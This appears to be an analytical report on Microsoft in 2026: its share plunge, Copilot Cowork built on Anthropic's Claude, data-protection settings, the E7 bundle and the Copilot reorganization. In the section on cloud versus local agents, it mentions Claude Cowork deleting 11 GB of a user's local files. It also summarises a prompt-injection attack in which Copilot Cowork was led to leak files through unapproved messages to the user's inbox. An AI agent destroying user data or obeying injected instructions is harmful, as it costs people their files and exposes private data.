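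Even if vendors replace the revenue, they may keep less of it as profit. MGI expects margins to improve as software becomes cheaper to provide, but Bain warns that running the AI will be a substantial and perhaps rising cost. Copilot's effect on Microsoft's margins supports Bain's view so far.

The argument is therefore strongest for programs that many people use for routine work, and it gives little reason to expect companies to stop buying business software. In February 2026 it was still unclear whether vendors could charge enough for agents, and most of the disagreement between investors was about this.

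### Microsoft's own shares

Microsoft's shares were flat for the year at the close on 28 January but about 11% below their October peak, according to the Bloomberg Opinion column *Microsoft Has Lost Its AI Sparkle* (Lee, 2026). By then, they had recovered any losses made after Cowork's launch.

Microsoft published its quarterly results that evening. The next day its shares fell as much as 12% and closed down 10% at $433.50, erasing $357 billion in market value, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft’s historic plunge* (2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026) noted that only Nvidia had ever lost more value in one session. Fortune (2026) gives a loss of more than $440 billion, but that is a midday figure.

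Microsoft's shares fell another 5% on 5 February, during the software sell-off, and closed the next day at about $401. They had lost about $81 since 28 January, roughly 60% of it on 29 January. Over the first quarter they fell 23%, compared with 7% for the Nasdaq, according to Semafor's *Microsoft down, OpenAI up on stock markets* (2026). It was their worst quarter since 2008.

Analysts gave several reasons for the fall on 29 January:

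- **Spending.** Microsoft's capital expenditures had risen 66% in a year, to $1.3 billion more than analysts expected.
- **Cloud growth.** Azure grew 38% after adjusting for exchange rates. This beat Microsoft's own forecast, but investors had been hoping for 39.4%.
- **OpenAI.** This one customer accounted for nearly half of Microsoft's backlog of contracts. Brent Thill, an analyst at Jefferies, pointed to doubts about whether OpenAI could pay, according to *Microsoft Shares Plunge 10%, Wiping Out Nearly $360 Billion in Market Value* (2026).
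- **Windows.** Microsoft's sales forecast for Windows and devices was more than $1 billion below what analysts expected.
- **Copilot.** Few business users had a paid seat, and UBS analysts wrote that it was not the reason for the growth in Microsoft 365's business revenue.

In GeekWire's view, the OpenAI share worried investors most. All of these reasons could hold even if no customers were leaving Microsoft for an agent. However, Azure's shortfall was partly due to Copilot, which had priority for scarce processors.

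Rivals featured more in the two downgrades that followed. On 5 February, Brad Reback of the bank Stifel stopped recommending the shares and cut his target price from $540 to $392. Tatananni's *Microsoft Stock Gets a Rare Downgrade* reports that Reback's main concerns were Azure's shortage of capacity and Microsoft's spending, and that he wrote that Google "appears to be rapidly gaining AI share". The article also mentions Anthropic's growing momentum, but in relation to competition in AI and cloud services, not to people giving up Word and Excel.

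Ben Reitzes of Melius Research downgraded Microsoft on 9 February, writing that Cowork could compete with Microsoft 365 and that Microsoft might have to make Copilot free to keep up, according to Oninvest's *Microsoft stock received its second downgrade in a week. What went wrong?* (2026). He also expected Microsoft to generate less cash than other analysts forecast. Reitzes was puzzled that Microsoft had not raised its spending plans for the year, while Reback wanted spending to grow more slowly than Azure. The shares rose about 3% on the day of the Melius downgrade, and 56 of 61 analysts still recommended buying them.

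Giving Copilot away would cost Microsoft at most $5.4 billion a year. Business customers paid more than $24.5 billion for Microsoft 365 in the last quarter of 2025, and at that rate, losing a tenth of the revenue would cost about $9.8 billion a year. Any investors worried about agents therefore had more reason to worry about the loss of ordinary Microsoft 365 seats than about Copilot, although Microsoft was still adding seats.

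Investors' fear of AI agents probably explains a good part of the fall in Microsoft's shares after 30 January, when other software shares also fell. It explains little of the larger fall on 29 January. By the end of March, investors also feared that soaring energy prices would disrupt plans for data centres and that Copilot was losing ground to rival chatbots.

### What share prices can show

While software shares fell, analysts raised their forecast for the sector's profit growth in 2026 from 17% to 21%, Bloomberg reported in March. Goldman's basket of software shares nevertheless sold for 22 times expected annual earnings, compared with an average of 52 over the previous decade. Investors had become less willing to pay for profits further in the future, which are the profits that agents would reduce if the argument about them is right.

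Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs said good results would often be "insufficient to disprove the long-term downside risk". An investor who expects companies to cut seats in 2029 has no reason to change their mind because those companies renewed them in 2026. The fall in share prices was therefore not evidence that customers had begun to leave. *Markets in Focus*, from the index company MSCI, found no sign of weakening earnings and suggested that share prices might be moving faster than the disruption itself.

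Vivek Arya of Bank of America thought the market was contradicting itself. Investors were selling chip shares because AI spending might not pay off, and software shares because AI might make existing programs obsolete, and he argued that both could not happen. But investors can reasonably sell both if they think each outcome is possible, and a company that would suffer in either case is then worth less. Microsoft was exposed to both risks, since it was spending heavily on data centres and earning much of its money from software sold per user.

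Some of the selling had little to do with judgements about particular companies. Investors had been moving from technology into sectors such as energy and consumer goods since the start of the year, and one fund manager described a "sell-everything mindset" to Singh and Ahmed. By the end of February, hedge funds' bets against software shares were at their highest level in 17 years. As the funds reversed those bets in March, their buying helped push prices back up.

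A falling share price can still harm a business, even if investors are wrong about it. Private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders, had more than $500 billion in loans to SaaS companies by the end of 2025, according to *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (BIS, 2026). If those lenders become nervous, a software company may find it harder to borrow even without losing customers. Microsoft had little to fear from tighter lending, but it did need to reassure its shareholders. *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI* (Kahn, 2026) described the company's new agent and software bundle of 9 March as an attempt to calm investors' fears about AI and SaaS.

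## Copilot Cowork, the agent Microsoft built with Anthropic

Copilot Cowork carries out multi-step office tasks using Anthropic's Claude models and the software behind Claude Cowork. Microsoft announced it on 9 March 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork. Microsoft had by then been buying Claude to use in Copilot for about six months, because customers had complained about Copilot's work in Excel and PowerPoint.

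### Why Microsoft paid for Claude

Holmes reports in *How Microsoft's New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella* that in the summer of 2025, customers told Microsoft that Copilot was buggy and not good enough at automating work in those two programs. Charles Lamanna, then one of the company's presidents, took the problem to Nadella and proposed paying Anthropic for its models. "At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna later said, in a remark Parekh (2026) quotes in *AI* from Holmes's report in The Information.

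Microsoft could use OpenAI's models at no extra cost under their partnership, so every answer from Claude would be a new expense. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, objected to the price. Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Claude was better at the mathematics in Excel and made better-looking PowerPoint slides. He also argued against "model monogamy", saying that if engineers spent years fitting Copilot to how one model behaves, they would find it very hard to bring in another.

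Lamanna presumably picked demonstrations that favoured his proposal. In September 2025, The Information had reported a similar opinion inside Microsoft, that Claude Sonnet 4 performed better than OpenAI's newer GPT-5 in "subtle but important ways", according to Engadget's *Microsoft reportedly plans to start using Anthropic models*. Both accounts rest on Microsoft's own judgement, but Microsoft had little reason to exaggerate Claude's lead because it could have used GPT-5 for free.

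Microsoft planned to keep Copilot's price the same, so it would have to pay for Claude out of its margin. Anthropic's models ran on Amazon's cloud, where Microsoft would pay for access, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot*. Microsoft was therefore willing to give business to its largest cloud competitor to improve its office software.

Microsoft added Claude to Copilot on 24 September 2025, first in the Researcher agent and in Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own agents (Microsoft, 2025). Customers had to opt in. Microsoft then introduced Office Agent, which makes presentations and spreadsheets from a request typed into Copilot's chat (The Information, *Microsoft Hopes Anthropic Will Solve Copilot Problems*). In March 2026 it brought Claude into ordinary Copilot chat for customers in Frontier, its early-access programme. Parekh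 also describes Critique, a feature in which Claude checks research produced by OpenAI's models.

The complaints and Microsoft's decision to buy from Anthropic both came months before Claude Cowork launched, so competition from that product cannot explain why Copilot struggled with spreadsheets in 2025.

### The bill and the router

By October 2026, Microsoft was on course to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year to power Copilot, according to Parekh. Microsoft had passed 30 million paid seats by July, so that comes to about $5.56 per seat per month, or nearly a fifth of the $30 list price. The real share was probably higher, because some customers paid less than $30 and Microsoft had fewer seats earlier in the year.

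爱范儿's *靠押注Claude，他成了微软下一任CEO热门人选* (2026), a Chinese retelling of Holmes's report, first claims that Lamanna had urged Microsoft to pay Anthropic $2 billion every year, but later describes the $2 billion as the expected payments for 2026. The second description matches Parekh's and is more likely to be right.

Microsoft had been on track to spend $1 billion in 2026 on its internal use of Anthropic's technology but later cut that projection by a third, according to Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*, which also cites The Information. That total includes Claude Code and Claude models inside Copilot, so adding it to the $2 billion could count some spending twice.

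As OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's during 2026, Lamanna reduced the cost partly by having Copilot use them more often in agent mode, which spends longer reasoning about a task in an Office program. Parekh writes that Microsoft can run OpenAI's models "for free", which presumably means without a fee for each use, since Microsoft still has to provide the processors.

His teams also built a router, a language model that reads each request and sends it to the cheapest model that can do the job well enough. Suppose 100 spreadsheet tasks would cost 10 cents each on Claude, or $10 in total. If the router sends 70 of them to OpenAI's models, Microsoft pays Anthropic $3 for the other 30. Most Office users leave Copilot in the automatic mode that uses the router, and 爱范儿 reports that profit margins improved noticeably.

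However, the router has to estimate how hard a task is before any model has attempted it. If it sends a difficult financial modeling task to a weak AI model, Microsoft saves money but the user gets a bad formula. Office Watch warned in the summer of 2026 that an AI feature could give different results from one month to the next while its button stayed the same, and that users often had no setting to require Claude.

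Microsoft was also moving some work to its own MAI models. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the change in July, but its headline greatly overstates it. The MAI models were handling tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook, a small fraction of the total, according to The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*, which cites Bloomberg. Even 90,000 a week would be only one request for every 333 paid Copilot seats. Three months later, Microsoft was still on course to pay Anthropic $2 billion.

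### How Copilot Cowork handles a request

One of the examples in Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork*, the announcement of 9 March, is getting ready for a customer meeting:

1. The user describes the result they want, such as a briefing and a set of slides for the meeting.
2. Copilot Cowork finds relevant material in the user's emails, meetings and files.
3. It turns the request into a plan and starts work in the background. It asks when something is unclear, and the user can change the plan or pause it.
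4. It writes the briefing, an analysis and the slides, and saves them in Microsoft 365, where colleagues can edit them.
5. It proposes further actions, such as blocking out time to prepare, and waits for the user's approval before it applies them.

A task can run for minutes or hours, and Microsoft suggests running a dozen at once. Its other examples are clearing a crowded calendar, researching a company and planning a product launch. These are Microsoft's own demonstrations, and the announcement includes no success rate for real work.

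The second step depends on Work IQ, the Microsoft layer that supplies Copilot with a user's work data and the connections within it. If a client moves a meeting in a Teams chat and changes the budget by email, an agent with Work IQ might notice both changes, while one limited to a folder of old slides would miss them. Lamanna told Cloud Wars that there were many great models and harnesses, and that much of Microsoft's own work went into bringing customers' data to the model. Work IQ does not clean up that data, and Citi's analysts had blamed messy data for some of Copilot's earlier trouble.

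Anthropic supplied most of the technology beneath that layer. Jared Spataro, who markets Microsoft's AI for business, told Kahn that Copilot Cowork uses Claude for reasoning and has the same harness as Claude Cowork. Microsoft had therefore bought the model and also adopted the harness, the software that gives Claude its tools and limits what it may do.

Microsoft added the security and auditing controls that large employers expect. The agent runs in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) in Microsoft's cloud. It signs in as the user and can open only what that user can, according to Microsoft's *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations*. The customer's existing security rules apply, and the customer can audit what the agent did.

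### Copilot Cowork and Claude Cowork compared

VentureBeat (2026) described the two products as having the "same DNA", but they were aimed at different buyers. The comparison below is as of March 2026.

| | Claude Cowork | Copilot Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Where it ran | On the user's own computer | In Microsoft's cloud |
| What it could read at the start | Folders the user opened to it | The user's mail, calendar, Teams chats and Microsoft 365 files |
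| How it reached other services | Connectors and plug-ins, including Google Drive, Slack and Salesforce | Mainly Microsoft's own services |
| Who set the limits | Mostly the user, folder by folder | The employer's administrators, with the user approving actions |
| Records for the employer | Sessions stayed on the user's computer | Actions and outputs open to audit |
| Price | From $20 a month | $30 per user per month on top of a Microsoft 365 subscription |
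| Who could get it | Any paying Claude subscriber, on Mac or Windows | Selected customers from 9 March, Frontier members from 30 March |

When Microsoft put its Copilot teams under one executive on 17 March, only selected test customers had Copilot Cowork. Microsoft opened it to Frontier on 30 March, in English only and for people with a Copilot licence, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026). The rollout began in the United States, according to a Microsoft support page (2026). The preview lasted until 16 June, when Microsoft made the agent generally available and began charging by use, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork launches worldwide* (2026).

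The price row is slightly too favourable to Claude Cowork, because the $20 plan is for individuals. A company that already paid for Copilot could also try Microsoft's agent during the preview without buying another licence.

### "A feature, not a bug"

Spataro presented the biggest difference in the table as an advantage, telling Kahn, "We actually don't work locally, and that's a feature, not a bug." He called Claude Cowork "a fantastic tool" but said it had limitations in a company because it lacked access to cloud data and raised security concerns when many employees used it.

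His point about data is exaggerated, because Claude Cowork could already reach Teams and SharePoint through connectors. VentureBeat similarly overstates the gap when it says Claude Cowork "simply cannot access" a worker's Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft's real advantage was that its agent had the data from the first request, along with information about how it was related.

His argument was stronger on running an agent across a large company. With Claude Cowork, 5,000 employees might each decide which folders to share, while Copilot Cowork let administrators apply rules they already had. A cloud agent also keeps working after the user closes the laptop, and Anthropic's later move to its own servers suggests that its customers wanted this too.

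Copilot Cowork runs in the cloud and has no access to the local disk, which also prevents an accident like the one in January, when Claude Cowork deleted 11 GB of a user's local files. Microsoft requires Copilot Cowork to get the user's approval before it edits or moves files in the cloud, sends messages, or changes meetings.

Microsoft says Copilot Cowork may still misinterpret ambiguous or overly broad requests. If someone asks it to decline "unimportant" meetings, it has to guess which ones are unimportant, and the approval step helps only if the user reads the list. A person with a dozen tasks running, each needing five approvals, has 60 decisions to make and will probably read the last ten less carefully than the first ten.

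Prompt injection is also a problem in the cloud. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described an attack that could leak a user's files through messages the agent could send to the user's own inbox without approval. Microsoft had presumably exempted those messages because mailing yourself seems harmless.

The permission rules protect less against such an attack than they appear to, because they only block files the user cannot open, and many employees can open thousands of files they never need. Copilot Cowork starts with access to everything the user is allowed to see, rather than a folder the user picks, as in Claude Cowork. This saves time but lets a successful attacker steal more.

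Users must also move local files, such as a folder of receipts on the desktop, to Microsoft's cloud before Copilot Cowork can work with them. The preview was of little use to people whose work was spread over Google Drive, Slack and specialist programs, and VentureBeat expected them to prefer Claude Cowork. By the general release in June, Microsoft offered nine plug-ins from other companies, including the legal AI firm Harvey and the financial data provider Morningstar, and planned eight more.

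Spataro was right that running Copilot Cowork in the cloud suits large employers that keep their work in Microsoft 365, but it's more of a drawback for a freelancer with files on a laptop.

### What administrators had to decide

Saying that Copilot Cowork ran inside Microsoft's security boundary also left out that Anthropic processed some of the data. Customers' administrators had to decide whether to allow this, and Microsoft changed the terms several times.

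When Microsoft first added Claude to Copilot in September 2025, it warned that its usual agreements on data protection, auditing and copyright did not cover Claude. Customers who turned Claude on sent data to Anthropic under Anthropic's terms. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025) concluded that "all bets are off" for companies that did so.

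Microsoft fixed most of this by making Anthropic a subprocessor, a supplier that handles customers' data under Microsoft's oversight and contracts. According to Microsoft, the new switch appeared in administrators' settings on 8 December 2025, and the arrangement took effect on 7 January 2026. Microsoft's data-protection terms and copyright commitment then applied to Claude in Copilot. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) welcomed the change and suggested that Microsoft could have avoided the fuss by making Anthropic a subprocessor from the start.

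Microsoft turned Anthropic's models on by default for most business customers, but left them off in the European Union, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway and Switzerland. Microsoft promises EU customers that it will process their data within the EU Data Boundary, and that promise didn't cover Anthropic's models. Administrators there could opt in, but those who had accepted Anthropic's terms in the autumn had to do so again.

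Microsoft did not offer Anthropic's models in its government clouds because they lacked FedRAMP certification, the US government's security approval for cloud services. Copilot Cowork required Anthropic as a subprocessor, so customers in those clouds could not use the preview.

Microsoft soon introduced a separate setting for Anthropic's models in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in the summer. According to Microsoft, it was on by default for European customers who joined after 25 March 2026. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* explains that some existing customers got the same default, and that unless they changed it, Anthropic would process their Excel and PowerPoint requests outside the EU boundary from 4 May. A European company could therefore have Claude switched off for Copilot Cowork but on for Excel.

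Everywan, a consultancy, describes another setting, which controls preview models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that retain what users type. Microsoft left these models off everywhere. If an administrator turns them on, Anthropic stops acting as Microsoft's subprocessor for them, so the customer loses part of the protection Microsoft added in January.

### The $99 bundle

On the day it announced Copilot Cowork, Microsoft also announced two products that would go on sale on 1 May, priced per user per month. Agent 365, at $15, lets a company's IT staff see, secure and manage all the agents its employees use, including agents from other vendors. Microsoft 365 E7, at $99, combines four products that would cost $117 separately, according to Kahn: the E5 office suite ($60), Copilot ($30), Agent 365 ($15) and the Entra Suite ($12), which manages sign-ins and access.

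E7 could offset the seat losses investors feared by increasing what Microsoft earns from each remaining seat. How much it helps depends on what a customer already buys.

| What the customer pays for now | Monthly price per user | Change on moving to E7 | Seats the customer could then cut before Microsoft's revenue falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 only | $60 | +$39 (65%) | 39% |
| E5 and Copilot | $90 | +$9 (10%) | 9% |
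| All four products separately | $117 | −$18 (15%) | None |

E7 is therefore a good answer to the fear of lost seats if it persuades E5 customers to buy Copilot for everyone, but a weak one if most buyers are companies that already had Copilot. The table also shows revenue, not profit, and Copilot costs much more to run than an ordinary office program.

Microsoft prices Agent 365 by the number of employees, which investors expected to shrink, rather than the number of agents. A company with 1,000 employees and 5,000 agents would pay $15,000 a month. If it cut its staff to 600 and doubled its agents to 10,000, Microsoft would have twice as many agents to keep track of but would earn only $9,000 a month.

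The product may still help Microsoft stay in charge of a customer's agents, even those from a competitor. Microsoft's *Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents* (2026) supports the need for it with a forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028, but Microsoft sponsored the research behind that forecast. The company's own experience is somewhat better evidence. Tens of millions of agents appeared in the Agent 365 registry during two months of preview, and Microsoft could see more than 500,000 agents inside the company, although a registered agent may do very little.

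Spataro rejected the idea that customers wanted a different way to pay. "Customers want per user right now," he told Kahn, though he allowed that this could change. Customers may well have wanted per-user pricing, since a fixed fee makes budgeting easier and leaves the vendor to cover the cost of heavy use. Microsoft was less willing to cover that cost, and three months later it began charging for Copilot Cowork by use.

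### What Microsoft gained and risked

Microsoft gained time by using Anthropic's harness. It already had agent features in the Office programs, but nothing that could work across all of them for hours on one request. With the harness, it could announce such an agent eight weeks after Claude Cowork appeared. Spataro more or less conceded that Anthropic had come first when he said that Anthropic had shown the value of agents and that Microsoft was "all about commercialization".

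Microsoft also gained a better product, though it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Claude. Microsoft made agent mode the default in the spring of 2026, and customer satisfaction rose in its internal data, 爱范儿 reports. But agent mode also used OpenAI's models, which were improving during the same months. Nimesh Mehta, chief information officer of the insurer National Life Group, found Copilot clearly better in a spring test than in 2023, when his staff had thought it useless, but most of them stayed with ChatGPT.

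Having two suppliers strengthened Microsoft's position with both. Spataro said a new model took the lead at least every 60 days. Copilot's customers no longer had to leave when OpenAI fell behind, and when OpenAI caught up, Microsoft could move work back and pay Anthropic less. Lamanna's argument against relying on one model held up well, even though the model he had wanted to buy lost some of its lead within about a year.

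Copilot Cowork was less flexible than Microsoft advertised. During the preview, the agent was unavailable if an administrator turned Anthropic off, although Microsoft told customers that their work was "not limited by one brand of models". Microsoft also depended on Anthropic for computing capacity. According to a notice that itelio reproduces, Claude would be available in Excel and PowerPoint only "based on available capacity from Anthropic".

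Anthropic had little to lose from the deal, because it earned money whether a company chose Copilot Cowork or Claude Cowork. Microsoft's announcement also showed large businesses that the technology behind Claude Cowork was good enough for Microsoft, which must have made it easier for Anthropic's salespeople to get meetings. Holmes's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* reports that by November 2026 Anthropic was selling features that let people use Claude inside Microsoft's Office programs.

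Microsoft also supplied Anthropic, which had agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, VentureBeat reports. Microsoft therefore stood to profit from Claude's growth even where Copilot lost a customer. By July 2026, Microsoft was training its sales staff to promote Copilot and its own models over OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to Sunil (2026), in *Microsoft trains sales staff to steer customers away from OpenAI, Anthropic*.

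Refusing to buy from Anthropic would probably have been worse for Microsoft. Its customers could already buy Claude Cowork, and offering them a weaker agent would not have removed that competition. Giving them a reason to prefer Microsoft's version was harder, because both products used the same model and harness. That reason had to come from Microsoft's own work on Work IQ, the administrators' controls and the quality of Copilot itself.

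## The reorganization of 17 March 2026

Eight days after Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, Nadella told employees about "two org changes". He put the consumer and business versions of Copilot under one head. He also took Mustafa Suleyman off the consumer version, which Suleyman had run for two years, so that Suleyman could concentrate on building Microsoft's own AI models. The two changes had partly different causes.

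### Who took over what

Since March 2024, two executives had each run part of Copilot. That month, Microsoft hired Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, from his startup Inflection AI to run a new division called Microsoft AI. Nadella announced in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* that Suleyman would run consumer Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. Rajesh Jha, who ran Office and Windows, kept the business version of Copilot.

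On 12 March 2026 Jha announced that he would retire on 1 July after more than 35 years at Microsoft. Jha and Nadella named no single successor in *Microsoft announces Experiences + Devices leadership changes*. Instead, four of Jha's executives would report directly to Nadella, who on 17 March gave three of them responsibility for part of Copilot.

| Executive | Main job before | Job from 17 March |
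|---|---|---|
| Jacob Andreou | Product and growth at Microsoft AI | The Copilot experience for consumers and businesses, including design, growth and engineering |
| Ryan Roslansky | Chief executive of LinkedIn, and head of Office since June 2025 | Microsoft 365 apps and the Copilot platform, shared with Clarke and Lamanna |
| Perry Clarke | Microsoft 365's core infrastructure | Shared with Roslansky and Lamanna |
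| Charles Lamanna | Business applications and agents | Shared with Roslansky and Clarke |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Microsoft AI, including consumer Copilot | AI models and superintelligence |

Andreou's experience was mostly in consumer apps. SAMexpert's *Microsoft's Copilot Reorganisation* says he spent eight years at Snap, the maker of Snapchat, while its daily users grew from 80 million to over 360 million. He joined Microsoft in 2025 and worked on products including Mico, an animated face for consumer Copilot. He now also had to satisfy IT departments, which care about permissions and audit records.

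Several executives still shared control of Copilot. Andreou controlled how it looked and worked, but three other people ran the Office programs and the platform beneath it, and Nadella did not say how they would divide the work. Siegler counted five "copilots of Copilot", all reporting to Nadella. Pavan Davuluri, the fourth of Jha's successors, runs Windows, which comes with consumer Copilot installed, but he was not on the new Copilot leadership team.

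### What Nadella and Suleyman wrote

Nadella argued mainly that AI products were turning from chatbots into agents. He said uniting the two Copilots would take Microsoft from "a collection of great products" to an integrated system that was simpler for customers. He also wanted the company's divisions to match the structure of its products, so it could deliver "more coherent and competitive experiences".

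Neither memo mentions weak adoption or names Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. Nadella and Suleyman come closest to acknowledging rivals with the word "competitive". Nadella cited Copilot Cowork as a sign of progress without mentioning that it used Anthropic's technology. The promise of a "more coherent" Copilot hints at a problem a little more strongly, since it suggests that the product was not coherent enough. Suleyman was blunter, writing "We all know this makes sense" about the merger.

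Executives seldom say in a published memo that a product is struggling, so their silence is weak evidence that Microsoft was content with Copilot. Nadella had privately warned that many employees at large paying companies were not using Copilot much. Microsoft also edited Suleyman's memo slightly before publishing it.

### What Reuters added

Microsoft said only that it was reorganizing its teams. Reuters added that the company was rushing to improve Copilot and drive better adoption, and that Gemini and Claude Cowork posed risks. The report's opening sentence is easy to misread because it begins with "Microsoft said" and then describes the rush, so the rush can seem to be part of Microsoft's statement.

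Reuters strengthened its wording about Microsoft's rivals during the day. In an early version, Sophia wrote that Microsoft wanted to compete better with companies such as Google and Anthropic, whose AI products had seen strong uptake. In the final version, Sophia and Babu wrote that Gemini's reception and the launch of agents such as Claude Cowork had posed risks to Microsoft's AI business and its wider software business. They did not attribute this claim to an analyst, customer or Microsoft executive, so it appears to be their own judgement.

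The judgement was reasonable, since investors had spent two months selling software shares for fear of AI agents. But Sophia and Babu did not write that the rivals had caused the reorganization, and even if the risk was real, it may not have been the reason Microsoft reorganized.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Nadella gives consumer Copilot to Suleyman and leaves the business version with Jha |
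| Early 2025 | Microsoft decides to build its own leading models, by Suleyman's later account |
| About June 2025 | Suleyman may already be preparing to change jobs, also by his own account |
| October 2025 | A new contract with OpenAI frees Microsoft to pursue superintelligence by itself |
| 6 November 2025 | Suleyman announces a superintelligence team |
| Late 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| 31 December 2025 | The quarter ends for which Microsoft reports 15 million paid Copilot seats |
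| 12 January 2026 | Anthropic launches Claude Cowork |
| 12 March 2026 | Jha announces his retirement |
| 17 March 2026 | Nadella merges the Copilot teams |

The disappointing seat count was from the end of December, before Claude Cowork existed. If low sales helped persuade Nadella to reorganize, he would have had that reason even without Cowork.

The executives' statements about long preparation are less conclusive, because they refer to different plans. Nadella wrote that he and Suleyman had been working "for some time" on the plan for AI models, and Jha used the same phrase about his succession. Suleyman wrote that he had been working with other leaders "in the background for a while now" on merging the two Copilots. None of them gave a date.

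Suleyman was more specific two weeks later, when he said he had been preparing for his new role for as many as nine months, according to Field in *Microsoft’s new ‘superintelligence’ game plan is all about business*. The preparations would then have begun in about June 2025, some seven months before Claude Cowork was released. He had good reason to present the change as his own long-held plan, since the alternative explanation was that Nadella had taken a product away from him. But he had called AI self-sufficiency "mission-critical" in April 2025, so at least his interest in building models predated the reorganization.

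### Two Copilots with separate owners

The split between the two Copilots had caused trouble long before Gemini 3 or Claude Cowork. In July 2024, The Verge published Warren's article *Inside Microsoft, nobody really owns Copilot*. Months after Suleyman arrived, Microsoft redesigned consumer Copilot to look much like Pi, the assistant he had built at Inflection. According to Warren's *Microsoft appoints a new Copilot boss after AI leadership shake-up*, the business version stayed as it was, so the two looked different and lacked a common set of features.

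Parker (2026), in *Microsoft Consolidates AI Leadership Towards a Unified Copilot Vision*, writes that customers had complained of inconsistencies between Copilots, and Microsoft's own surveys had found confusion over the many versions. Nadella had run into the problem himself when the business Copilot could not help him with a public web page.

The duplication became a bigger problem when both sides introduced agents. On 26 February 2026 the consumer side announced Copilot Tasks, an agent that works in the background with its own computer and browser and can, among other things, find urgent emails and draft replies. Eleven days later, Lamanna's side announced Copilot Cowork, which also works in the background and handles email. The business agent had access to company files, which the consumer agent did not need, but someone with both work and personal email could reasonably wonder why Microsoft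 needed two agents.

This is the best explanation for the merger. It fits the dates, Nadella's stated aim of a simpler product, and what Microsoft did later. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* that the company had started combining the apps themselves by August.

It does not explain why Nadella waited two years to undo a division he had made. Warren thought Microsoft had needed the change "for years".

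### Jha's retirement

Jha's departure helps explain the timing. Merging the Copilots while he ran the business version would have meant taking a major product from either him or Suleyman. Once Jha had decided to leave and Suleyman wanted to build models, Nadella could appoint Andreou without a fight over who lost a product. This explanation is an inference from the dates, but it fits them better than the idea that Microsoft was suddenly responding to a competitor.

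The retirement did not require a merger, because Nadella could have given Jha's part of Copilot to Lamanna and left the consumer version where it was. Jha told his staff that he intended to "minimize changes" and that Copilot's priority was unchanged, which gave no hint of the larger reshuffle five days later.

Microsoft also reorganized so often that the March 2026 change need not have had a dramatic cause. SAMexpert counts five restructurings in two and a half years, which is generous because it includes the launch of the Copilot brand in September 2023 and the hiring of an engineering executive in October 2024. Still, Nadella had already changed who ran parts of Copilot or Office in March 2024 and June 2025.

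### Models of its own

Most of Suleyman's new job stems from Microsoft's wish to have its own models. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that Microsoft's earlier contract with OpenAI barred it from doing its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The contract also limited how much computing Microsoft could use to train any one model.

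In the June 2026 Decoder interview *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, Suleyman said that Microsoft had decided in early 2025 to develop its own models and then negotiated the new contract to allow them. He said the main reasons were that Microsoft could not depend forever on another company for such valuable technology and that OpenAI had become a competitor by selling ChatGPT directly to businesses. OpenAI was also both a supplier to Microsoft and a major customer of its cloud business.

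Both memos give another reason, the cost of goods sold (COGS), which here means mainly the cost of the computing needed to answer customers' requests. Suleyman told Field that Microsoft's new transcription model needed half as much spending on processors as other leading models. He later told Decoder that Microsoft's own Maia 200 chip was 30% cheaper than Nvidia's GB200, and that a model designed for the chip delivered 1.4 times the performance per watt. The 30% figure concerns the chip's price and the 1.4 figure its electricity use, so they cannot simply be multiplied into one total saving.

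Owning a model replaces a supplier's fee with a large training bill, which pays off only if enough people use the model. Suppose a model costs $500 million to develop and saves one cent per request. Microsoft would break even after 50 billion requests. Its compliance tool recorded 24 billion Copilot interactions in the last quarter of 2025. If each interaction were one request and the new model could handle them all, breaking even would take a little over six months. In practice it would take longer, but Microsoft is one of the few companies with enough traffic to recover such a cost.

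Suleyman had made the case for building cheaply in April 2025, when he described Microsoft's strategy as playing "a very tight second". Microsoft would let others pay to advance the technology, wait three to six months and then build something cheaper for specific uses. By February 2026 he wanted models at "the absolute frontier", according to OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties*. This bigger ambition could plausibly explain why he would give up running a consumer product, but not why Microsoft needed to merge that product with the business one.

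### How much the rivals explain

The plan to reorganize was already under way in 2025, before Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, but the launch may have sped it up. In the nine weeks between the launch and the reorganization, Microsoft's shares fell and an analyst warned that Cowork could compete with Microsoft 365. Copilot Cowork also made it easier for Nadella to emphasize agents, but he could have made the same case with Copilot Tasks and the agent features already in Office.

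Gemini is a more likely influence on the decision about consumer Copilot than Claude Cowork is. It was already gaining users quickly in the spring and summer of 2025, when Suleyman says his preparations began, and by late 2025 a manager was comparing Copilot with Gemini in an email exchange with Nadella. However, ChatGPT was still much larger than either Gemini or Claude Cowork.

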